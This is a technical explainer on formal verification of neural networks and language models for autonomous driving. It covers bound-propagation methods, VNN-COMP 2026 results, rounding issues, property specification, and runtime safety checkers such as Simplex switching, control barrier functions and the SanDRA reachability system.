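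Vorobyov and Ilyushin give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes *y*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *y*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the second computes *z* = *y*₁ + *y*₂. The interval method puts both *y*₁ and *y*₂ in [−2, 2], and therefore *z* in [−4, 4]. But *z* equals 2*x*₁, so its true range is [−2, 2]. For *z* to reach 4, *y*₁ and *y*₂ would both have to equal 2, which requires *x*₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. The interval method doesn't rule this out because it doesn't track that *y*₁ and *y*₂ depend on the same *x*₂.

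CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, preserves the relationship between quantities that share inputs. It works backwards from the output and rewrites each quantity in terms of the original inputs. Here the output becomes (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂), *x*₂ cancels, and CROWN gets the exact range of 2*x*₁, which is [−2, 2].

Interval bounds get looser with depth. If the first layer of this example is applied ten times, the true outputs lie within ±32, but the intervals double at every layer and end at ±1,024. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the effect on real networks by substituting intervals for some of CROWN's intermediate bounds. The final bounds barely changed with two layers, but they shifted by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. Bounds that loose are still correct, but they rarely prove the property being checked.

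Linear bounds lose precision too, because ReLU has a bend at zero. If its input *x* may lie anywhere between a negative *l* and a positive *u*, CROWN encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

λ*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

The slope λ can be any value from 0 to 1. A refinement called α-CROWN tunes it separately for each neuron (one sum and the activation applied to it), but some gap between the lines always remains.

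Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases. Consider a network with two neurons, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5), for *x* between −1 and 1. Its output is zero for negative *x*, then rises, and levels off at 0.5. A verifier asked to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.6 could proceed as follows:

1. Intervals put the first neuron in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so *y* is at most 1. That is too loose.
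2. Linear bounds with the best slope show that *y* is at most 0.75, which is still too loose.
3. The verifier splits the inputs at *x* = 0, where the first neuron bends. For negative *x* both neurons output zero. For the rest, the first neuron is simply *x*, and new linear bounds give at most 0.5. Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete.

All these methods are sound, meaning they never declare a false property proved. Intervals and CROWN are incomplete because they may end with "unknown". Branch-and-bound is complete, so with enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample. But each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 30 neurons can produce about a billion.

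### What attention and softmax add

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network whose central operation is attention. For each token, attention computes a "query" and a "key", which are lists of numbers. It multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get a score for how much the second matters to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores *s* into positive weights that add up to 1:

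softmax(*s*)ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*_K))

The network then uses these weights to average information from all *K* tokens.

The first difficulty is that attention multiplies two factors that both depend on the input, whereas in a linear layer one factor is a fixed weight. The product of two varying numbers forms a saddle-shaped surface, which a plane fits badly, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. If a query value *q* and a key value *k* both lie between −1 and 1, the upper bound from earlier work is *q* − *k* + 1. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1 this bound is 3, although the true product is −1. A second plane, *k* − *q* + 1, is exact at that point but just as poor at the opposite corner. Liu and colleagues combine the two planes, which lets them reuse existing techniques for ReLU. They tested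 this on 1,400 tasks with ten models that classify text as positive or negative, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of an early language model. Their bounds were tighter than those of the earlier method for most tasks, but took somewhat longer to compute. All ten models only classify text, whereas a driving model that explains its decisions also generates text.

Softmax is the second difficulty, because every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly. If the verifier has a separate range for each score, the worst case always has each score at either the minimum or maximum of its range. For 16 tokens that leaves 65,536 combinations, and the paper proves that checking 17 of them is enough.

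Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested the method on small image classifiers for handwritten digits. When the classifier only had to tell 0 from 1, and each pixel could change by 3% of its range, the share of images with a proof rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose from 0.1% to 1.2%. On randomly generated attention problems with slightly less noise, the method certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, under 1% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Alpamayo 1.5 takes in 16 camera frames at once, which gives it far more than 32 tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that their softmax bound is the tightest possible from separate score ranges, so a tighter verifier has to track how the scores depend on each other.

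### The 2026 competition

The best public measure of the field is VNN-COMP, a yearly contest in which the organisers run every verifier on the same tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Ten of the tools ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for each wrong answer.

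The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 92%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. These are high scores, but the tasks differ greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Network | Result of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 139 proved, 47 refuted, none open |
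| Photo classification (VGG16) | 138 million parameters, about 150,000 inputs | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 proved, the rest open |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | None proved, 36 of 45 refuted |
| Object detection (simplified YOLO) | Images of 52 by 52 pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Distance to a vehicle in generated images | Up to 68 million parameters, 5 inputs | 8 proved, 12 refuted, 1 open |

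Verifiers have become faster at the collision-avoidance tasks. When researchers first posed these tasks, verifiers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The 2026 winner solved many of them in about two seconds.

The most worrying result for driving comes from the traffic sign networks. The best of the three classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but the winner found noise that changes the answer in four out of five tasks. These networks round their internal values to +1 or −1 to save computing power, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

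Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, far more than the winner, but there is reason for caution. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the main track. The designers also removed the easiest images, so the winner's 61.5% understates what it could prove on an ordinary selection of images.

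Alpamayo 1.5, with about 10 billion parameters, is some 70 times the size of VGG16 and 130,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer. Its weights alone take up 20 GB at 16 bits each, or 40 GB at 32 bits, and the verifier needs more memory to store bounds. Memory is an easier problem than the looseness of the bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed bounds for a network with about a billion weights in one very wide layer, and by splitting the work across two GPUs they cut the peak memory on each from 27 GB to 13.5 GB. But that network had a single hidden layer and no attention, while a driving model has many layers, and the bounds get looser with each one.

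Language models are also hard to verify because the software picks one token at each step and feeds it back in, so a tiny change in the numbers can switch the model to a different sentence. Verifiers handle such switches poorly. One group that contributed tasks to VNN-COMP had a system in which one network selects which second network to run. The verifiers could not handle the selection, so the group had to train a single larger network to replace the system. Alpamayo's path generator also uses random numbers and refines its output over several rounds. A verifier could treat the random numbers as extra inputs, but it would then have to bound the result for all their possible values.

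### Is there a proven barrier?

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem belongs to the class NP because a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it and looking at the output, and it is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace the result to a 2017 paper that translates 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of short conditions, into a question about a network.

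All current complete methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Nobody has proved that a complete verifier must use a search that is exponential in the worst case, although Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that it must. Whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms is the P versus NP question, which is open. Researchers used to rely on an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT needs exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Neither result provides a fast verifier, because an algorithm can beat exponential time and still be too slow to use, and rewriting a large network as a 3-SAT problem makes the problem much larger.

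NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may be easier to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 random 3-SAT puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, rewritten as small networks. Four tools solved them all. Known methods produce bounds that are too loose and need too much computation to verify a 10-billion-parameter model today, but better methods could change that.

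### Proofs and rounding errors

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a proof about the network may not hold for the program in the car. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because the format has too few digits to hold the difference. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

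In earlier years, Ladner and colleagues accepted a counterexample if it met the stated conditions within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. For 2026 they ran every counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

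Such conflicts apparently still occur. One benchmark has 50 tasks on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the vehicle ahead. The winner reported proofs for 34 tasks, and two other tools each reported counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one task must have both a proof and a counterexample. No tool lost points, so the counterexample was probably a borderline case within the tolerance.

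An error of 0.0001 hardly matters in a steering or braking command, and engineers can prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error. PyRAT, the third-placed tool, can also account for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Rounding matters more for generated text. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the text after it may change too. Compressing a model's weights to fit the car's computer changes the numbers far more than rounding does, so a compressed model, like a distilled one, needs its own proof.

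Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 incorrect answers in the main track, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Writing the property down

A faster verifier would still need a property to verify. The property "the output stays the same under small pixel noise" is easy to state because it only compares each pixel with its original value. There is no such formula for "the car brakes for every pedestrian in its path", because the set *X* would have to contain every possible image of a pedestrian in the car's path, and nobody can define that set in terms of pixels. Such a definition would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, which could be installed in the car. The rules in the previous section avoid this problem by using predicates such as "precedes", but those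 predicates apply to a list of objects that is already given, whereas an end-to-end model has to identify the objects from the pixels.

This helps explain why the field has concentrated on small changes to images. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) observed that most work up to then concerned such changes, and many of the 2026 benchmarks still do. In the vision transformer tasks, each colour value may shift by only one level out of 255. Another benchmark covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, one of which is only a hundredth of a millimetre. Rain, glare or a dirty lens changes an image far more, and stress tests are used to examine how driving models behave under such conditions.

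Proofs can cover larger input changes if developers train the network to be easy to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses such networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained for shifts of 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value classified 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 66.0%. A network trained for shifts of 8 levels classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%.

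A robustness certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one image, and the car's cameras will capture images outside that neighbourhood on the next drive. The certificate does not show that the network's original answer was right. If the network overlooks a pedestrian in the original image, the certificate proves that it overlooks the pedestrian in all the neighbouring images too.

The benchmark with generated images in the table above takes a cleverer approach. Its designers trained one network to generate images of the view from a car with another vehicle a given distance ahead, and a second network to estimate that distance from the image. They then verified the two as a single network with five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings. The property they verified therefore has a physical meaning, namely that the estimate is close to the true distance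 for every distance in a given range. A similar benchmark covers an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, and the winner solved all 60 of its tasks.

These proofs hold only for images that the first network, the generator, can produce, which measure at most 64 by 64 pixels in the car example. If it cannot produce an image of a lorry in fog, the proofs do not cover that case. This method shifts the main difficulty from verifying the network under test to showing that the generator is realistic, which requires comparing its images with real ones.

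### Proposed ways round

**Randomised smoothing** adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes a majority vote, so it does not require analysing the network's internals. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability *p*, no change to the image with a total size below σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) can alter the vote, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, this limit is about 0.58.

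The method's main advantage is that it works for a network of any size. But the 0.58 is a total for the whole image, and spread evenly over 150,000 values it allows a change of less than half a brightness level in each. The software has to estimate *p* from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to the vote, not to a single run of the network. Alpamayo 2 Edge takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to produce one trajectory, so 1,000 runs one after another would take about three minutes. The theorem also assumes that the vote is between labels, so engineers would need a different version for trajectories. Even then, the guarantee would cover only pixel noise.

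**Model checking of the text** analyses what a language model writes. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) start from one prompt and get the model's probabilities for the next token. They keep the most likely tokens, up to a fixed maximum number, until these cover a set share of the probability, such as 80%. Repeating this step for each continuation produces a tree of possible texts. A standard program for analysing random processes then computes the probability that, for example, a text about a winning player contains words that refer to men.

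For Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, that probability was 3.65% within the next five tokens. Building and checking the tree took more than 13 hours. The model is much larger than the networks in VNN-COMP, but the guarantee is far narrower. If each step keeps 80% of the probability, the texts in the tree may account for only about a third of the total after five steps (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a result of zero would not show that the event is impossible. The guarantee also applies to only one prompt, and the probabilities changed markedly when Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with "athlete" or another near-synonym.

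In driving, the approach would best suit a model that chooses manoeuvres. If the model may answer only "yield", "stop" or one of a few other commands, software can compute the probability of each answer without cutting any branches. But those probabilities apply only to one scene, and each new camera frame creates a new prompt.

**Extracting an automaton** would replace the model with a simpler machine that long-established algorithms can check. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states, reads a text symbol by symbol and assigns it a number, such as a probability. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for approximating a one-layer transformer by such an automaton, with a bound on the error. The procedure needs a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. Even a limit of two tokens gives about a billion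 texts with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the table would have around 10^18 entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and have not run the method on a real model. The method also assumes that inputs come from a finite list of symbols, which fits words much better than camera images.

**Verifying a small part** is the most practical of these ideas, because today's tools can handle small networks. One VNN-COMP benchmark, safeNLP, shows how this might work with language. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks only the classifier, on regions that contain many rewordings of the same sentence. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 tasks and refuted 662 of them, so the classifier often failed even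 in the regions its designers had trained it to handle. The successful proofs did not cover the large language model, so the guarantee does not apply if that model places a new rewording outside the region.

A carmaker could use a small verified network to check for a vehicle ahead while a large model drives. The small network would catch some of the large model's errors, but it could not check whether the model had interpreted a police officer's gesture correctly, because a network small enough to verify is unlikely to be able to interpret the gesture itself. Verification has worked best on networks like those of ACAS Xu, which have few inputs, each with a physical meaning. The positions and speeds in a planned trajectory also have physical meanings, so proofs about the car's motion can succeed even when the model that planned it is far too large to verify.

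## Checking each decision before the car acts on it

Engineers can leave the language model unverified and pass its output through a small, verified checker. The model proposes a manoeuvre or a path, and the checker accepts it, corrects it or replaces it with a fallback. If the checker works and has the right information, the car stays safe whatever the model proposes, so a proof has to cover only the checker and the fallback.

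Simplex switching, control barrier functions and reachability analysis are the main techniques for building such a checker.

### Switching to a simpler driver

The Simplex design has three parts. An unverified advanced controller normally drives the car. A baseline controller drives more cautiously, and engineers have good reason to trust it. A decision module monitors the car's state and hands control to the baseline controller when the car is about to leave a safe region. *Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and applies it to a vision-language-action model.

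The baseline controller can prevent a collision only if it takes over early enough, so the safe region includes only the states from which it can still do so. A car driving at 50 km/h, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, is already outside the safe region because it needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². To calculate the boundary of this region, engineers must know how hard the car can brake, how long its delays are and what other road users might do.

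A crude check can make driving worse. Li and colleagues tested checks on LMDrive, an open driving model built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, in the CARLA simulator. They ran 16 routes in eight towns, five times each. One check made the car brake hard whenever the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below two seconds. On a fine-tuned version of LMDrive, this check cut the driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for infractions, from 32.49 to 22.02. The car completed 34% of its routes on average instead of 45%, and its infraction record also got worse. The check raised so many false alarms that the car kept stopping and restarting until the simulator counted it as blocked.

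A fixed time-to-collision threshold of two seconds triggers too early in some cases and too late in others. It triggers when a car is 9 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, although braking at 6 m/s² would remove the speed difference within about 2 metres. When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 30 m/s, the threshold triggers only once the gap has shrunk to 60 metres, but the car needs 75 metres to stop at the same braking rate.

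Li and colleagues also built a full Simplex switch. It compared the model's path with the navigation command and handed control to CARLA's own rule-based driver if, for example, the path went straight on before a left turn. The switch never triggered in 96 logged runs. Even so, in one configuration, where the researchers had given the model better descriptions of the scene, the driving score fell from 40.45 to 35.74 because the software around the switch permanently capped steering at 80% and throttle at 90% of the maximum. The better-informed model steered harder to avoid hazards, and the cap cut those manoeuvres short. Nobody had checked whether this seemingly harmless cap was safe in every situation.

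### Correcting an action as little as possible

A control barrier function is a formula *h* that assigns a number to each state of the car. The number is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits an action only if *h* does not fall too fast:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α*·*h*

In the simplest version, *α* is a constant, and the closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it must approach. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above *h*(0)·e^(−*αt*), which never reaches zero, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there.

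Suppose the car approaches a stationary lorry and must stay at least 5 metres away. Then *h* is the gap minus 5 metres, and it shrinks at the car's speed *v*. The condition becomes *v* ≤ *α*·*h*. With *α* = 0.3 per second, the car may drive at up to 12 m/s when the gap is 45 metres and up to 6 m/s when it is 25 metres, and it must be stationary at 5 metres.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the model's proposal that meets the condition. At a gap of 45 metres, it leaves a proposed speed of 8 m/s unchanged but reduces 15 m/s to 12 m/s. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as computationally fast and minimally invasive, and cites projects that apply them to vision-language-action models for robot arms.

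The guarantee fails if the car cannot carry out the permitted actions. A car travelling at 20 m/s and slowing along the limit above has to brake at *α*·*v*, which is 6 m/s². With *α* = 0.5, this rises to 10 m/s², which is more than many cars can manage even on a dry road. Engineers therefore have to choose a barrier function that matches the car's dynamics, which is harder when the car can steer as well as brake and when the obstacles move.

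The filter can also leave a vehicle safe but stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the safe action closest to a bad proposal may not bring the robot closer to its goal. If the model keeps steering into an obstacle, the filter keeps stopping the robot at the edge but doesn't guide it around. The paper adds a preference for actions that follow a route past the obstacle, without loosening the safety condition. A car behind a broken-down lorry would need something similar.

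*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, notes that a barrier function does not show whether the estimate of the current state is valid or whether the model's proposal makes sense. In the example, the filter uses the 45-metre gap without checking it.

### Computing where the car can go

Reachability analysis calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the self-driving car could be in at a given time under a model of its dynamics. A car that starts at 20 m/s and can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s² will have travelled between 17 and 23 metres after one second, and between 28 and 52 metres after two. The software then removes every position that another road user may occupy. If no positions remain at some moment, the car has no collision-free way to continue.

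The result depends on how the software predicts the movements of other road users. A most-likely prediction gives each of them one future path, such as straight on at constant speed. A set-based prediction covers everything they could do within stated limits. If a car driving at 20 m/s can brake or accelerate at up to 12 m/s², it could be anywhere from 17 to 47 metres further on after 1.6 seconds, and from 17 to 114 metres after three seconds. Set-based predictions soon cover the whole road, so they are practical only over short periods unless traffic rules narrow them down.

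A related method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, calculates the states from which the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision even if other road users act as badly as the limits allow. *DualShield* (2026) combines this method with a diffusion-based planner and tests it among aggressive simulated drivers. An earlier method, DualGuard-MPPI, had no collisions in this test but drove hesitantly, with long trips and jerky control. DualShield was also safe and drove more smoothly, but it took longer to compute than the methods it was compared with because it looks up many safety values while planning.

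### How SanDRA checks a language model

SanDRA, the system by Lin and colleagues whose safe-distance formula appeared earlier, uses reachability analysis to check the manoeuvres a language model chooses. It works in a repeating cycle of five steps.

1. Software fills sentence templates with data about the scene. The text gives the type of road, the weather, the neighbouring lanes and the ego vehicle's speed, steering angle and acceleration. For each nearby vehicle it gives the lane, distance, speed and sometimes the time to collision. A passenger's wish, such as "drive faster", can go in as well.
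2. The language model reasons about the text and returns a ranked list, usually of three action pairs. Each pair joins one of four actions along the road (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate, stop) with one of three across it (stay in lane, move left, move right). There are 12 combinations, and the software offers the model only those that the road layout permits.
3. Software translates each pair into temporal logic and can add formulas for traffic rules.
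4. Starting with the model's favourite, SanDRA computes the reachable sets that fit the formula and avoid the other vehicles. It rejects the pair if the set becomes empty at any step before the planning horizon ends, and then tries the next. It passes the sets of the first surviving pair to a path planner, or lets the controller carry out the pair directly.
5. In parallel, SanDRA computes a fail-safe trajectory. The car follows it if no pair survives, or if the language model answers too late or produces nonsense.

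The formulas are short, with *a* for acceleration in m/s²:

| Action | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | G(−0.2 ≤ *a* ≤ 0.2) | Acceleration stays close to zero |
| Accelerate | G(*a* > 0.2) | The car speeds up throughout |
| Decelerate | G(*a* < −0.2) | The car slows down throughout |
| Stay in lane | G(in current lane) | The car always occupies its present lane |
| Move left | FG(in left lane) | The car reaches the left lane and stays there |

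These definitions are rigid. For example, speeding up to enter a gap and then easing off fits none of the speed formulas, so SanDRA cannot represent it as a single action.

The result also depends on the length of the horizon. At the German junction described earlier, the model's first suggestion failed a check with a 2.5-second horizon because the reachable set was empty after 2.4 seconds, when the predicted position of the vehicle ahead filled the remaining space. The same manoeuvre would have passed with a 2.3-second horizon, because the set was tiny at that point but not yet empty.

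### What a passed check proves

The reachable-set check proves only that rejected actions are unsafe, although Lin and colleagues describe the accepted actions as "provably safe". Computing the exact reachable set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA computes a larger set that encloses it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set is empty, the exact one must be too, and the rejection is correct under the predictions used. But the exact set may be empty even when the larger one isn't, so an unsafe action can pass the check.

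SanDRA's check could accept a lane change for which no drivable path exists, because it models the car as a point that can accelerate at up to 6 m/s² along the road and 4 m/s² across it. Starting from rest, such a point can move 2 metres sideways in one second without moving forward, which a real car standing close behind a lorry can't do.

A path planner can close part of this gap by using a realistic model of the car to find an actual path inside the set. The path shows that the car can continue safely until the path ends, if the given predictions hold. It does not show that the car is safe after that, and by then the car may be heading for a situation it cannot escape.

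The guarantee lasts because the fail-safe trajectory must end in a state that remains safe indefinitely, such as a standstill or, on a motorway, a handover to a cruise controller with its own safety proof. The car starts with a valid fail-safe trajectory and carries out a new action only if that action leaves it with another valid one. Otherwise, it follows the one it already has. By induction, the car always has a safe trajectory to follow.

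The induction holds only under its assumptions. SanDRA assumes that its list of obstacles is complete, and Lin and colleagues limit the guarantee to cases where other road users behave in line with the assumed traffic rules and models. A driver going the wrong way down a motorway may break those assumptions. Ice may also break them if the fail-safe trajectory relies on braking at 6 m/s².

### Results in simulated traffic

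Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier system in which a language model chooses manoeuvres with the help of remembered drives. They used highway-env, a simple motorway simulator, in three settings: four lanes with moderate traffic, four lanes with dense traffic and five lanes with dense traffic. Each setting had ten random starting situations, which they ran three times each. A run lasted at most 30 steps of 0.2 seconds, or six seconds of driving. The results for four lanes with dense traffic were:

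| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with fail-safe braking | Distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | Has no fail-safe | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, most-likely predictions | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, set-based predictions | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

The most-likely predictions assumed that other cars keep a constant speed. When a car ahead braked, the action that SanDRA had approved could be unsafe, and the fail-safe braking sometimes came too late. In moderate traffic, this version of SanDRA crashed in five of 30 runs, compared with two for DiLu. The difference is small, but it suggests that a formal check adds little if its predictions are wrong.

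With set-based predictions, SanDRA had no collisions in any setting. The 90 runs without traffic rules add up to nine minutes of driving from 30 starting situations, far too little to estimate how often rare crashes would occur. The other cars in the simulator also followed a standard car-following model, so they probably never exceeded the limits SanDRA assumed for them.

The simulator had no emergency manoeuvre, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command as the fail-safe action. The runs were collision-free, which shows that set-based checks with hard braking worked in these situations. However, the runs did not test a computed fail-safe trajectory, which the lasting guarantee depends on, so the induction behind that guarantee remains a theoretical result.

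When the check included traffic rules, the car spent about 26% of its steps in fail-safe braking and, in the dense four-lane setting, covered 70 metres instead of 89. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the car too close to the one ahead, so it first had to brake to restore the distance. That took about 1.6 seconds of each six-second run and would matter less on a long drive. But on a busy motorway, the gap becomes too short again whenever another car cuts in. Lin and colleagues suggest relaxing the rules or repairing paths that break them, but tried neither in this study.

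Set-based prediction also made the car brake abruptly more often. When the check did not include traffic rules, the car obeyed the rule against braking abruptly without reason in only about half of the steps in dense four-lane traffic. No car hit it from behind in the simulator, but on a real road, braking hard for something that doesn't happen could cause a rear-end collision.

### What the language model adds

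GPT-4o, the cloud model in these tests, took 5.56 seconds on average to answer. A small Qwen3 model running on a desktop computer took 0.67 seconds. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. Lin and colleagues also had the software check all 12 combinations in random order without a language model, which was faster than waiting for the model's answer.

So the software could check every combination and then choose among the safe ones using a rule such as "take the fastest safe action and avoid needless lane changes". Because the check provides the safety, the language model contributes only a preference, which may reflect the weather, a passenger's wish or the wider situation.

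The experiments do not show how much that preference helps. In simulation, Lin and colleagues compared SanDRA only with DiLu, which also depends on a language model, not with a simple rule for choosing among verified actions. In 800 recorded city scenes, at least one of the three suggestions passed the check 99.8% of the time on average. But staying in lane is usually safe, and fewer than 2% of the recorded drivers did anything else. Where the human driver had moved to the right, GPT-4o's first suggestion never matched the driver's action.

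The model also received a text description of the same vehicles and lanes that the check used, so it had little chance of detecting anything new. A model that receives camera images could contribute more, for example by recognising that a lane is about to close. Lin and colleagues list this as future work.

### When the answer comes late

At 20 m/s, a car travels 111 metres in the time GPT-4o needed and 13 metres in the time Qwen3 needed. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulator must have paused while GPT-4o ran, whereas real traffic would have kept moving.

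The deadline for an answer is the last moment when the fallback would still work, which depends on the scene. If a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue and can brake at 6 m/s² after a 0.4-second delay, it needs about 41 metres to stop. It can wait 2.9 seconds for an answer if the queue is 100 metres ahead, but only 0.9 seconds if the queue is 60 metres ahead. Qwen3's average time would meet both deadlines and GPT-4o's would meet neither, but an average doesn't show how long the slowest answer takes.

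A car with a fail-safe trajectory can handle a missed deadline safely because it starts to brake as planned. Late answers still make the ride slower and less comfortable, and if they are common, the car brakes too often for anyone to want to ride in it or drive behind it. An answer that arrives on time can also be out of date, because it is based on the scene at the moment the model received its input. A gap in the next lane may have closed since then, so the check has to run on fresh data just before the car acts.

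Several companies avoid the problem by keeping slow models out of the fast control loop. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls vision-language models "too slow for real-time control", which is the reason for the slow-adviser design described earlier. PlusAI (2025), a developer of self-driving trucks, pairs a fast driving model named Reflex with a vision-language model named Reasoning, which suggests actions such as slowing down or shifting lanes. Mobileye leaves steering, braking and immediate safety to a layer that runs dozens of times a second, according to Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*. In such designs, the car keeps driving without the slow model's advice if that advice is late.

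Even a well-optimised model can be slow for driving. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) compressed a 7-billion-parameter NVIDIA model until it responded in about 500 milliseconds, and they propose running it once or twice a second alongside the main driving software. If a hazard appears just after one image is taken, the model can't detect it until the next image, so its response can come 1 to 1.5 seconds after the hazard appears. At 50 km/h, the car travels 14 to 21 metres in that time.

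A path generator has no faster planner to fall back on. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so a car could continue along the previous path for a while if the next one were late. This is safe only if a checker keeps comparing the old path with new sensor data. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its Halos operating system as including a scheduler with predictable timing. Such a scheduler can reserve computing time for the checker, but it cannot make a long explanation arrive sooner.

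### What a check on motion misses

A motion check, like the safe-distance rule, depends on the objects, lanes and speeds that other software gives it, so it can approve a path that hits a cyclist the software failed to detect. A wrong map can also make the check fail. If roadworks have shifted the lanes by two metres and the map still shows the old ones, a rule that keeps the car in lane could reject the correct path and approve one that leads into the barriers.

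Errors of meaning are harder to catch because the resulting motion can look normal. SanDRA takes the speed limit from its surroundings, such as traffic signs, so if the software reads a 30 sign as 80, the check enforces a limit of 80. If a driving model mistakes an exit lane's speed sign for its own and slows to 40 km/h on a motorway, it still keeps a safe distance from everything ahead, so a check on that distance would not catch the error. Li and colleagues point out that RSS, barrier functions and ordinary Simplex switches work with distances and speeds and were not designed to detect a misunderstood direction or a hallucinated object.

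Waymo describes a vehicle on fire beside lanes that are physically clear. Its vision-language model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. If the model failed to recognise the fire, a collision check would still allow the car to drive past. *LSRE* (2025) lists other cases that geometric rules and logical templates cannot fully express, including yielding to emergency vehicles and obeying an officer instead of the traffic light.

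Some researchers have tried to add more meaningful rules. *GuardAD* (2026) puts a logic-based guard on language models that drive. In one simulated test, it prevented a mistaken right turn that would have ended in a collision. Across the whole test, it raised the share of routes completed successfully from 8.46% to 12.32%. About seven in eight routes still failed, so a guard like this can block some of a model's mistakes without making it a competent driver.

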